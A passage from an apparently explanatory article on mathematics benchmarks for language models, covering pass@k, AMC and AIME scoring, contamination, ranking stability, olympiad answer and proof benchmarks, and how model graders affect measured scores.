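| Qwen3 14B | 74.6% | 91.2% | 65% |

Llama 3.2 3B mostly lacks the ability to solve the problems it misses, since 64 attempts bring it only about three more. For the stronger models, inconsistency accounts for two thirds or more of the shortfall. Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 14B can each solve all but three or four of the problems, but in a single attempt they also miss some that they can solve. R1-Distill 1.5B is mainly inconsistent on the AMC set but mainly lacks the ability on AIME 2025, where extra attempts closed only 16% of its shortfall.

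The pass@1 reported for R1-Distill is probably too low, as it was in the same team's test on MATH-500, so part of the model's apparent inconsistency may come from the test settings. If its true pass@1 is the 71.5% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, and it can solve at least 86.4% of the problems within 64 attempts, inconsistency still explains about half of its shortfall from 100%.

Luck can also raise pass@64. The imaginary model that answers with random digits has a pass@1 of about 5%, but in 64 attempts it would almost certainly hit every single-digit answer, for a pass@64 of about 42%. Real models don't guess so evenly, and their wrong answers tend to repeat. Llama 3.2 3B's pass@64 of 22.5% shows that 64 attempts need not produce many lucky hits. Still, a model may have guessed the answers to a few of the problems it solves only once in 64 tries.

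Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B further with their own method, which rewards longer attempts at problems the model gets wrong and shorter solutions to those it gets right. This raised its pass@1 from 74.6% to 81.4% and its pass@64 from 91.2% to 98.4%. The model then solved almost every problem at least once in 64 attempts, so nearly all of its remaining pass@1 shortfall came from inconsistency.

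Choosing well among many answers recovers some of this hidden ability. The Qwen team used a reward model, a second model that scores solutions, to choose among 256 answers from its 1.5-billion-parameter model, which raised the score from 24 problems to 29. When the model could also run Python code, it solved 20 problems with a single answer, 31 with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 36 when the reward model chose among the 64. Running code gave the reward model better answers to choose from, although it did not make a single attempt more reliable.

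### Use in 2026

AMC 2023 is now used mainly in papers that compare training methods on small models. *UnifiedPlayers* (September 2026) includes it, as does *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (October 2026), which trains models to use tools. Small models still make enough mistakes on it for one method to beat another. Reports on new general-purpose models tend to start with harder tests. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, uses AIME 2025 for mathematics in English and has no AMC set. Papers that still use AMC now treat it as the easy end of the range, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* labels it "Easy", below AIME and OlympiadBench.

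## AIME and its thirty problems a year

Students who do well on the AMC 10 or AMC 12 qualify for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). In recent years, roughly the top 6% to 8% of AMC 10 entrants and the top 13% to 15% of AMC 12 entrants have qualified. The MAA invites the best AIME entrants to the national olympiads, USAMO and USAJMO, and eventually picks the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad from among them.

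Students have three hours to solve 15 problems without calculators, and the problems get harder roughly in order. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A correct answer earns one point and there is no penalty for a wrong one, so students have no reason to leave a blank, and a student's score divided by 15 can be compared directly with a model's pass@1.

In most years from 2000 to 2026, the MAA set two papers: AIME I, and an alternate called AIME II for students who could not take the first. Both took place in February in 2026, according to the MAA's calendar. The benchmark for a given year combines the two papers, which is why it has thirty problems. Entrants have recently solved about 6 of the 15 problems on average:

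| Year | Mean on AIME I | Mean on AIME II | Average of the two, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.28 | 4.40 | 29% |
| 2024 | 5.89 | 5.45 | 38% |
| 2025 | 6.16 | 6.24 | 41% |
| 2026 | 6.26 | 6.55 | 43% |

R1-Distill 1.5B scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, or 4.3 problems per 15-problem exam, fewer than the 5.7 students averaged that year. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 54.4%, or 8.2 problems per exam.

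### One problem and its answer

The first problem of the 2025 AIME I is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The solution is short:

1. In base b, "17" means b + 7 and "97" means 9b + 7.
2. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 divides 9b + 7 exactly when it divides 56.
3. Because b is greater than 9, b + 7 is at least 17. The only divisors of 56 that large are 28 and 56.
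4. So b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

The natural answer is a pair of bases, and adding them gives a single whole number. AIME writers often end problems this way, and when the answer is a fraction m/n, they ask for m + n, as in the rewritten AMC problems.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so an answer checker only has to compare two integers after dropping any leading zeros (070 matches 70). This avoids the trouble that fractions, roots and intervals cause on MATH. A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, compared with one in five on the original multiple-choice AMC.

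A response can still hit its token limit or put its answer outside the box, and with only thirty problems, a few such cases noticeably change the score. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new contests as soon as students have taken them. It samples four answers per problem, so one misread answer changes an AIME score by 0.8 percentage points. The team therefore has a second model compare each answer with the reference, and checks by hand whenever that model disagrees with the program that extracts the answers. Its software also flags suspiciously short responses and those that contain the correct number in their working when the program extracted a different one.

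### How thirty problems affect a ranking

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so models of similar ability can swap ranks from run to run. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) measured how many runs a ranking needs to become stable. They tested 20 models 80 times on each of four sets: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, and problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT (HMMT) and Brown (BrUMO) tournaments.

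Their method starts by treating every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each problem. If c of a model's K answers to the problem are correct, the estimate becomes

(c + 1) / (K + 2)

Three correct answers out of eight give 0.40, slightly above the plain fraction of 0.375. The model's score is the average of these estimates over all N problems. It equals (K × average accuracy + 1) / (K + 2), so it rises whenever average accuracy rises, and the two always rank models in the same order. Average accuracy is the usual estimate of pass@1, which means that the new score changes nothing in a table of rankings. What it adds is an uncertainty, whose square is

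sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / [N²(K + 3)]

where qᵢ is the estimate for problem i. This stays above zero even when a model gets every answer right, a case in which the ordinary formula gives an error of exactly zero.

For the main comparison, the team took 11 of the models and used their order after all 80 runs as the reference. They drew runs at random from the 80, allowing repeats, and added them one at a time until the order matched the reference and stayed that way. Over 100,000 repetitions, ranking by average accuracy took 27.1 runs to settle on the Brown set and 44.2 on HMMT. The best of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 took 48.5 on the Brown set and 69.5 on HMMT. On the two AIME sets, the pass@k rankings often failed to settle within 80 runs. The average-accuracy ranking always settled within 75 runs on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 it sometimes had not settled after 80.

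A roughly correct order takes far fewer runs. Ranking models by their average accuracy over ten runs put about 95% of pairs in the reference order on all four sets.

Pass@k is less steady because it depends heavily on the problems a model rarely solves. If one model solves a problem 50% of the time and another solves it 70% of the time, their pass@8 on that problem is 99.6% and 99.99%, so a large difference in reliability almost disappears. If they solve it 1% and 3% of the time, their pass@8 is 7.7% and 21.6%. Ten runs will usually contain no correct answer from either model, so they provide very little information about the problems where pass@8 differs most.

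The comparison also favors average accuracy because the reference ranking is average accuracy over the same 80 runs. Pass@8 measures success within eight attempts, so it may correctly rank models differently, as when s1.1 gained more than DeepScaleR at pass@10 but less at pass@1. The experiment supports estimating pass@1 directly when that is the quantity of interest, but it doesn't show that pass@k is an inaccurate measure of how often a model succeeds within several attempts.

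Hariri and colleagues also simulated models with known success probabilities on thirty problems. Two of these models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 runs, the simulation ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 199 runs. By the same arithmetic, ten runs would rank them correctly about 64% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

The team gave neighboring models the same rank unless the difference was clear at the 95% level. This sorted the 20 real models into 11 ranks on AIME 2025, 13 on AIME 2024 and 14 on each of the other sets. The small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 had the second-highest average on all four sets, behind a 30-billion-parameter relative and ahead of several models with 14 to 32 billion parameters.

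These intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs, because they estimate a model's average success on a fixed set of problems. For R1-Distill 1.5B on AIME 2024, they leave out the 6.7-point standard error from the choice of problems, which 80 runs do not reduce. A model's rank can change considerably on a new set of problems. With the intervals taken into account, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, ranked fifth on AIME 2025, sixth on AIME 2024, and eleventh on both HMMT and BrUMO.

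The interval is much wider when it accounts for the choice of problems. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) reports 8.4% ± 8.1 points on AIME 2026 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a 30-billion-parameter model without training in long reasoning. Fang, Hua and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem, then repeatedly drew thirty problems from the original thirty, with repeats allowed, and measured how much the average varied. A single run at that score would have an interval of about ±10 points, so sampling 32 times as many answers narrowed it by only about a fifth. On MATH-500, the same model scored 68.8% ± 4.4 points with four answers per problem.

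The team also trained four versions of the model on different collections of mathematics. These scored between 8.2% and 12.0% on AIME 2026. The version trained on the team's own textbook collection came second, 1.8 points behind the best, or about half a problem. Comparing the versions problem by problem would cancel some of the error they share, but half a problem on one exam is weak evidence that one collection is better than another.

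Rankings of small models can also change with the exam year. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, used reinforcement learning to train versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then sampled 32 answers to each problem from AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. They trained one version on competition problems, using a checker that rewarded correct answers, and another on everyday chat requests, using a reward model that judged the whole response without a reference answer. The chat version scored higher on AIME 2024, but the mathematics version scored higher on 2025 and 2026. Over all 90 problems, the mathematics version scored 14.3% and the chat version 11.7%.

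That 2.6-point difference is not much larger than the variation between training runs. Another version, trained twice with different random seeds, scored 14.4% and 12.9%. On AIME 2026, the untrained model even had the highest pass@32, with 11 of the 30 problems (36.7%), against 9 (30.0%) for the mathematics version and 8 (26.7%) for the chat version.

### Why scores were higher on AIME 2024

R1-Distill 1.5B and the larger R1-Distill models are among many that scored higher on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. Contamination is an obvious possible explanation, since only the 2024 problems were online when DeepSeek trained these models.

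MathArena provides a cleaner test because its team runs models within hours or days of a contest, too soon for a developer to have trained on the new problems. To allow for a change in difficulty, Balunovic and colleagues plotted each model's score on AIME 2024 against its score on AIME 2025, along with a line showing the scores of students at the same percentile in each year. For example, if students had needed 10 points to reach the top tenth one year and 11 the next, a model that scored 10 and then 11 would lie on the line.

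Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than the line predicts. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, was about 40 points above it. The gaps were much smaller on the HMMT tournament. The team attributes this to HMMT being less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

The adjustment is necessary but may not be enough. Students found the 2025 papers slightly easier, averaging 41% against 38%, so their scores are no reason to expect models to do worse that year. But a paper that is easy for students can still be hard for models. Models in MathArena averaged 68.6% on number theory and 48.8% on combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, across the 2025 contests. Replacing three number theory problems with combinatorics problems would lower an average model's AIME score by about 2 points. A change in the mix of topics could contribute to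 a drop, but it would have to be extreme to lower scores by 10 points.

Later results show that difficulty for models can change by more than that. In Vollmer's tests, Qwen3 8B scored 9 points higher on AIME 2026 than on AIME 2025, and SmolLM3 scored 6 points higher. Both models came out in 2025, so neither could have trained on the 2026 problems. The students' average rose by just over 1 point. Because all models are tested on the same thirty problems, an exam that happens to be hard for models lowers nearly every score at once. The large number of models above MathArena's line is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

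Difficulty could thus explain most of a 10-point gap, but it explains a 20-point gap poorly and cannot explain a 40-point gap. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of some AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025, which is direct evidence of memorization. Contamination almost certainly raised some models' AIME 2024 scores, but it is unclear by how much for any particular model.

New contests can also contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web with an AI research tool and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025. For the problem about bases discussed above, they found a Quora post asking in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7, which is the same question with the first step already done. Other matches were looser. For the second problem of AIME II, the search found a divisibility question with different expressions.

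The team concluded that these were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results. That is reasonable for strong models, which would solve easy problems anyway, but less safe for small ones, because weak models get most of their points on easy problems. R1-Distill 1.5B scored 20.0% on AIME 2025 in MathArena's test, the equivalent of six problems. If it had seen two or three of the easy ones in training, a large part of its score could come from memory.

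The main advantage of AIME 2025 was that models released before February 2025 could not have trained on its problems, but any later model may have.

### Frontier models reach the ceiling

In mid-2024 the strongest models solved only a few AIME problems. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a leaderboard that averages eight runs on the sixty problems from the 2024 and 2025 exams, shows how scores have risen since.

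| Model | Released | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | 14.0% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 71.5% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 98.1% |

The largest jump in scores came with OpenAI's o1, when models began to reason at length before answering. The same effect appears in later models that let users turn this reasoning on or off. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.9% without extended reasoning and 95.4% with it, and its average output grew from about 1,300 tokens per problem to about 17,700.

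By autumn 2025, frontier models were outscoring nearly all the students. The top 1% of entrants scored 84.4% on AIME 2025, and GPT-5 scored 95.0% in MathArena's tests. MathArena gives that score an interval of ±3.9 points and a rank between first and ninth. The interval is too narrow for predicting a score on a new exam, because it treats the 120 answers as independent when they are four answers to each of 30 problems.

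Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because the top scores are close to 100%. On its last leaderboard, dated April 16, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.1%, or 9 wrong answers out of 480. Ten other models were within 2.5 points (12 answers) of it.

Small models still fell short of a perfect score in 2026, and their results varied widely. In Vollmer's tests on that year's exam, the general-purpose reasoning models with 3 to 9 billion parameters scored between 40.8% and 78.8%, with Qwen3.5 9B the highest. On AIME 2025, Qwen3.5 9B scored 71.3%, about the same as the 70.0% that MathArena measured for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. However, Qwen3.5 9B is recent enough to have trained on those problems. A few small models with special training in mathematics, such as VibeThinker-3B, scored much higher on AIME 2026.

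Small models without long reasoning scored far lower. Yin and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens and measured 7.7% accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model over the three exams from 2024 to 2026. Their eight training methods raised this to between 11.4% and 14.3%, or about two problems in fifteen. An 8-billion-parameter base model rose from 8.5% to at most 15.7%, and Llama 3.2 3B stayed between 2% and 4% with or without the training.

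AIME still separates small models well in 2026, since their scores range from near zero to about 80% or more, but it is of little use for ranking the best frontier models.

### Fifteen problems a year from 2027

In August 2026 the MAA announced a different format for the 2027 AIME, saying it needed to protect the contest's integrity. Students will take it at Pearson test centers within a two-day window, in two 90-minute halves of eight and seven problems. There will be no AIME II, so the contest will have 15 new problems a year instead of 30.

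Halving the number of problems multiplies the standard error by √2, or about 1.41, and makes each problem worth 6.7 points. For a single run, the standard errors are:

| Model's average success rate | 30 problems | 15 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.4 points | 11.8 points |
| 50% | 9.1 points | 12.9 points |
| 75% | 7.9 points | 11.2 points |
| 95% | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |

A small model with a true average of 75% could easily score from 53% to 97% in one run on the new exam. Averaging more runs will not remove the error from the choice of problems. For R1-Distill 1.5B, that error would grow from 6.7 points to about 9.5, and ten runs would leave a total error of 9.7 points, compared with 6.9 on thirty problems. The ±8.1-point interval around Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base's score of 8.4% would widen to about ±11.5 points.

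Developers could combine the 2027 and 2028 exams to reach thirty problems, but by then the 2027 problems would have been online for a year. Adding other new contests avoids that. MathArena's model rankings on AIME, HMMT and the Carnegie Mellon contest CMIMC correlate above 0.8 with one another, so these contests measure much the same ability. MathArena's overall score is the average of those three and BrUMO. For a model that solves half the problems, a fifteen-problem AIME would raise the standard error of that average in one run from 4.4 points to 5.0.

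## Olympiad problems, with answers and with proofs

The best AIME entrants go on to national olympiads, but some "olympiad" benchmarks are much easier than AIME. In the 2025 re-tests, R1-Distill 1.5B scored 52.4% on OlympiadBench and 22.3% on AIME 2025. Other olympiad benchmarks are harder than AIME. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 in MathArena's tests, and a later version of it scored 60.8% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

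Most of these benchmarks also leave out proof writing, the main skill olympiads test. IMO contestants get six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each, and they have to prove their answers.

### Four sets with final answers

| Set | Problems | Source | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench, English mathematics without pictures | about 675 | past contests | a program |
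| Omni-MATH | 4,428 | past contests | a language model |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 30 | one new contest | a program and a language model |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | past olympiads, with the problems altered | a language model |

OlympiadBench, released in February 2024, has about 8,500 mathematics and physics problems in English and Chinese, some from China's college entrance exam. GPT-4V, a frontier model at the time, solved about 18% of the full set. Papers on small models usually use only the text-only English mathematics problems with checkable answers.

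Omni-MATH followed in October 2024 and labels each problem by subject and difficulty. The best model in its original evaluation, from OpenAI's o1 family, solved about 61% of the problems. Both sets reuse contest problems that have been online for years, and Balunovic and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to tell real progress from memorization.

HMMT, the Harvard-MIT tournament for high-school students, avoids that problem when evaluators test models on a new exam. Its answers can be fractions or roots. Eight of the twelve models in MathArena's table scored lower on HMMT than on AIME. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 88.3% on HMMT, while gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, scored 89.2% and 75.0%, respectively. The top 1% of students scored 84.4% on AIME and 66.8% on HMMT.

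HMMT can refer to different problem sets. MathArena uses the February 2025 round. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) adds the November round, for a total of 60 problems. *USA* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on merging models trained in different subjects, uses the February 2026 round.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google, 2025) introduces IMO-AnswerBench, a deliberately hard set of 400 problems, with 100 each from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The researchers rated 30 problems as below IMO level, 129 as equal to the easiest problems on an IMO paper, 126 as medium and 115 as equal to the hardest.

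The team then altered the problems so that a model could not answer them from memory. One original problem asks for the largest possible m in terms of n, and the answer is 2n − 1. The new version sets n to 25, so the answer becomes 49, and adds an irrelevant function and set of random integers. Every model tested scored lower on the altered problems. Memorization could explain the drop, but so could the irrelevant additions.

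In 2025, GPT-5 scored 65.6% on IMO-AnswerBench. It solved 74.8% of the geometry problems and 46.4% of the combinatorics problems. A version of Google's Gemini Deep Think had the best score, 80.0%.

Results for small models depend on who ran the test. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports 55.8% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 83.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Vollmer measured only 38.5% for Qwen3.5 9B, a newer and larger model than the Qwen3 one. That 17-point gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely cause. Vollmer's scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test on 200 of the 400 problems, and the two teams may also have used different answer checkers. Scores should therefore be compared only within the same table.

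### Why small models find OlympiadBench easier than AIME

Leaving out proofs removes many of the hardest olympiad problems, but the rest can still be hard. IMO-AnswerBench has no proofs either, and in Vollmer's tests Qwen3.5 9B scored 38.5% on it, compared with 71.3% on AIME 2025. The difference comes from which problems the makers chose. OlympiadBench's English mathematics problems include many short questions from contests well below IMO level, such as the American Regions Mathematics League and Canada's Euclid contest. Each AIME paper starts with a few easy problems and gets hard quickly.

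Answer formats probably do not explain the gap. OlympiadBench accepts expressions, intervals and pairs of numbers as well as whole numbers, so its checker could reject more correct answers than an AIME checker would. But olympiad answers can also be easier to guess. Luong and colleagues note that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it, because a solver can try small cases and extend the pattern.

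Some of the advantage may come from training data, since all of OlympiadBench's problems were public by early 2024. Contest problems can get into training sets within a few years. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* started with 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 and removed those that appeared in its models' training and tuning data, which came mainly from a public collection called DAPO. This left only 6 of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025.

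OlympiadBench's problems are as old as the ones that mostly disappeared, so a score on it is weaker evidence of how well a model solves new problems than a score on a recent AIME. Their age does not show that R1-Distill 1.5B had seen them, or how many points it would have gained if it had. A model can also learn useful methods from old problems without memorizing their answers.

### Answers that need a judge

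An olympiad answer can be a function, a set of numbers or a bound that depends on n. Luong and colleagues give the example of a reference answer written (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) and a response of "all real numbers except −4". The two are equivalent, but the strings differ and an algebra program cannot parse the phrase. Some benchmarks avoid this difficulty by including only problems whose answers a program can check.

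IMO-AnswerBench instead uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finds the final answer in a response and decides whether it matches the reference. The team compared its decisions with those of human graders on 800 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders: correct | 517 | 8 |
| Human graders: wrong | 1 | 274 |

The judge was wrong on 9 of 800 answers (1.1%). It rejected 1.5% of the correct answers and accepted 0.4% of the wrong ones, so it lowered the measured accuracy from 65.6% to 64.8%. For a model that scores 65% on 400 problems, the standard error of one run is about 2.4 points, much larger than the judge's effect.

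Those figures may be too optimistic for small models. Both models in the check were among the strongest of mid-2025 and presumably stated their answers clearly. A small model may give two answers, or stop halfway through a sentence, and the check does not cover such cases well.

Checking final answers, however accurately, does not show whether the reasoning was sound. One problem adapted for IMO-AnswerBench originally asked for a proof that a certain angle is 45°. The rewritten version calls the angle γ and asks for γ/3, so the answer is 15. Because the angle is the same in every triangle that fits the conditions, a solver can get this answer by constructing one such triangle and measuring the angle. The benchmark would give this full marks, though it would earn almost none at an olympiad.

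### Grading a proof from 0 to 7

Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows what a proof has to contain. Given positive whole numbers k and d, contestants must show that for every large enough odd number n, all the digits of nᵏ written in base 2n are greater than d. One proof goes as follows:

1. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0. Since nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ, it has at most k digits, in places 0 to k − 1.
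2. The digit in place i is the whole part of r/(2n)ⁱ, where r is the remainder of nᵏ on division by (2n)ⁱ⁺¹.
3. Both nᵏ and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ are multiples of nⁱ⁺¹. So r equals nⁱ⁺¹ times the remainder of a power of n on division by 2ⁱ⁺¹. Because n is odd, that remainder is at least 1, and r is at least nⁱ⁺¹.
4. The digit is therefore at least the whole part of n/2ⁱ. If n is greater than 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1), this is at least d + 1, whatever the place.

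The problem has no final answer to check, because any larger bound on n would also work. A response could also state a correct bound but omit the key part of the proof, which is the reason in step 3 that the remainder is not zero.

Olympiad graders give each proof a whole number of points from 0 to 7. The organizers write a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, setting out what typical kinds of progress are worth, according to *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), a blog post by a grader at both contests. One scheme in the QED-Nano paper gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for proving that a sequence stays bounded and 2 for proving that it eventually repeats. Luong and colleagues suggest four standard grades for model-written proofs: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for some relevant progress and 0 for nothing useful. Their graders could also give the numbers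 in between.

Pass@1 requires each attempt to be marked right or wrong, so it does not apply to these grades unless someone sets a pass mark. Suppose one model gets 7 points on three problems and 0 on the other three, while another gets 3 points on three problems and 4 on the other three. Both have 21 of 42 points, or 50%. If only a 7 passes, their pass@1 scores are 50% and 0%. If 3 points are enough, they are 50% and 100%. Most proof benchmarks therefore report the average grade as a percentage of full marks, which is not the same as the share of problems solved.

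### From under 5% to full marks

In early 2025, models that did well on final answers could hardly write a proof. *AI Math Models Score Under 5% on Olympic Math Proofs*, a summary by aimodels-fyi, reports that human graders marked the leading models' solutions to the six USAMO problems shortly after the March exam, and that every model got less than 5% of the points. Five percent is about 2 points out of 42. In MathArena's procedure for proof contests, two graders mark each solution independently, without seeing the model's name, against a scheme modeled on the contest's own.

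Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* recalls that no model did well on the USAMO at first. Its author thought at the time that models such as OpenAI's o3-mini had much of what they needed to solve many of the problems, and Gemini Deep Think solved one of the harder ones within a few months.

Luong and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and proofs in the summer of 2025. They wrote IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 basic and 30 advanced problems, and had experts grade the responses.

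| Model | IMO-AnswerBench | Proofs, basic | Proofs, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, later version | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO version | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The advanced problems are harder than a typical IMO-AnswerBench problem, so part of the drop comes from difficulty. But the basic problems range only from below IMO level to IMO-medium, and DeepSeek-R1's score on them was still half its score on IMO-AnswerBench. GPT-5 and o4-mini also have nearly equal scores on answers but very different scores on proofs.

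By then, models could have trained on the USAMO problems. Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's model that uses more computation, scored 76.2% on them and 11.1% on the 18 new problems in the advanced set. The new problems may be harder, but o3 also scored lower on them, with 15.1% compared with 52.4% on the USAMO problems.

At the IMO in July 2025, the best publicly available models scored just under 40% in MathArena's grading, while special systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) in the *South China Morning Post*. RedNote received the problems after the students had sat the exam, allowed no human help, and submitted the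 solutions to the IMO organizers for grading. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its Celia system. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants had a perfect score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

Perfect scores quickly became common among frontier models. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports scores for five models on the same six problems, with 7 points for a complete argument and 0 for anything less. Claude Fable 5 solved all six, both in Anthropic's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, a system that has a model work on a task over many rounds. The open model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its maker's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, so the software around a model can change its score by more than 11 of the 42 possible points.

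With all-or-nothing grading, the total score is also a pass rate, so 20.7 points out of 42 means solving 49% of the problems. But there are only six problems, compared with thirty on AIME, so for a model that solves half the problems, the standard error of one run is about 20 percentage points, or 8.6 points out of 42. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 in one run, one point above the gold medal cutoff, but another run could easily have fallen below it.

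Many IMO scores also come from searching through many attempts and selecting among them, which pass@1 would not count. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's official entry, which scored 30 points. Three versions of a 550-billion-parameter model started each problem with 384 attempts. Two of the versions then checked every proof 16 times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 checks found it complete and correct. If none passed, the models revised the best proofs and tried again, for up to eight rounds. The run used about 2.3 billion tokens.

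### Small models that write proofs

An experienced evaluator on Qu and colleagues' team read sample proofs from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model, and found obvious flaws in many of them, such as circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications. The evaluator linked these flaws to training that had rewarded only the final answer.

Qu and colleagues trained the same model to write proofs and called the result QED-Nano. They first trained it on 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model. They then used reinforcement learning, with gpt-oss-20b grading the model's attempts against a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem. During this stage the model also practiced continuing from summaries of its progress, written by another small model, so that it could work on a problem for longer than one response allows.

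The table gives average grades over three attempts per problem for the two proof sets, and accuracy for IMO-AnswerBench. ProofBench is another set of contest proof problems.

| Model | Billions of parameters | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| QED-Nano, before reinforcement learning | 4 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
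| QED-Nano | 4 | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| QED-Nano with a search | 4 | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 30 | 27.6% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 43.1% | 47.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-V2 | 685 | 57.9% | 60.6% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not published | 58.7% | 66.7% | 83.2% |

Training specifically for proofs mattered more than size across much of this range. QED-Nano and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model are level on final answers, but QED-Nano is 12 points ahead on one proof set and 19 on the other. On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all its improvement came from imitating the larger model's proofs, and reinforcement learning added half a point. Reinforcement learning added almost 12 points on ProofBench and 10 on IMO-AnswerBench, although the training never rewarded a final answer by itself.

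The search brings QED-Nano close to Gemini 3 Pro by running several attempts in parallel, summarizing them and starting again from the summaries. This took an average of 2.0 million tokens per problem on IMO-ProofBench, 22 times as many as a single attempt. Qu and colleagues estimate that it is still at least three times cheaper than running Gemini 3 Pro. The fair comparison of ability in one attempt is QED-Nano's 40.0% against Gemini 3 Pro's 58.7%. Newer frontier models have since passed Gemini 3 Pro, which dates from late 2025.

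*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a higher score, 72.9% on IMO-ProofBench, for a larger NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. The model repeatedly wrote, checked and revised its proofs, and its score on the advanced half of the benchmark rose from 40.7% in the first round to 53.4% in the fifth. NVIDIA's researchers caution against comparing their result directly with QED-Nano's, because the two teams used different models as graders.

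### Pass@1 when a model grades the proofs

Expert graders are too slow and expensive for thousands of proofs, so most of the 2026 results above use a model as the grader. A pass@1 score also requires a rule for turning the grader's judgment into a pass or a fail. Fang and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each of 300 university textbook exercises, most of which require proofs. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reviewed every solution eight times with access to a reference proof, and a solution passed only if no review found a substantive error. Pass@1 is the fraction of the 4,800 solutions that passed. Training on textbook proofs raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base from 13.3% to 43.9%.

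The grader's mistakes change such a score in a way that can be written down. Let s be the true share of correct proofs, a the chance that the grader passes a correct proof, and b the chance that it passes a flawed one. Then

measured pass@1 = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of flawed ones. A strong model with a true pass@1 of 60% then gets a measured score of 58%. A weak model with a true pass@1 of 10% gets 18%, and half of its accepted proofs are flawed. The measured gap between the models is 40 points, when the true gap is 50. Sampling more solutions or adding more problems narrows the error bars around 18% but does not bring the score closer to 10%.

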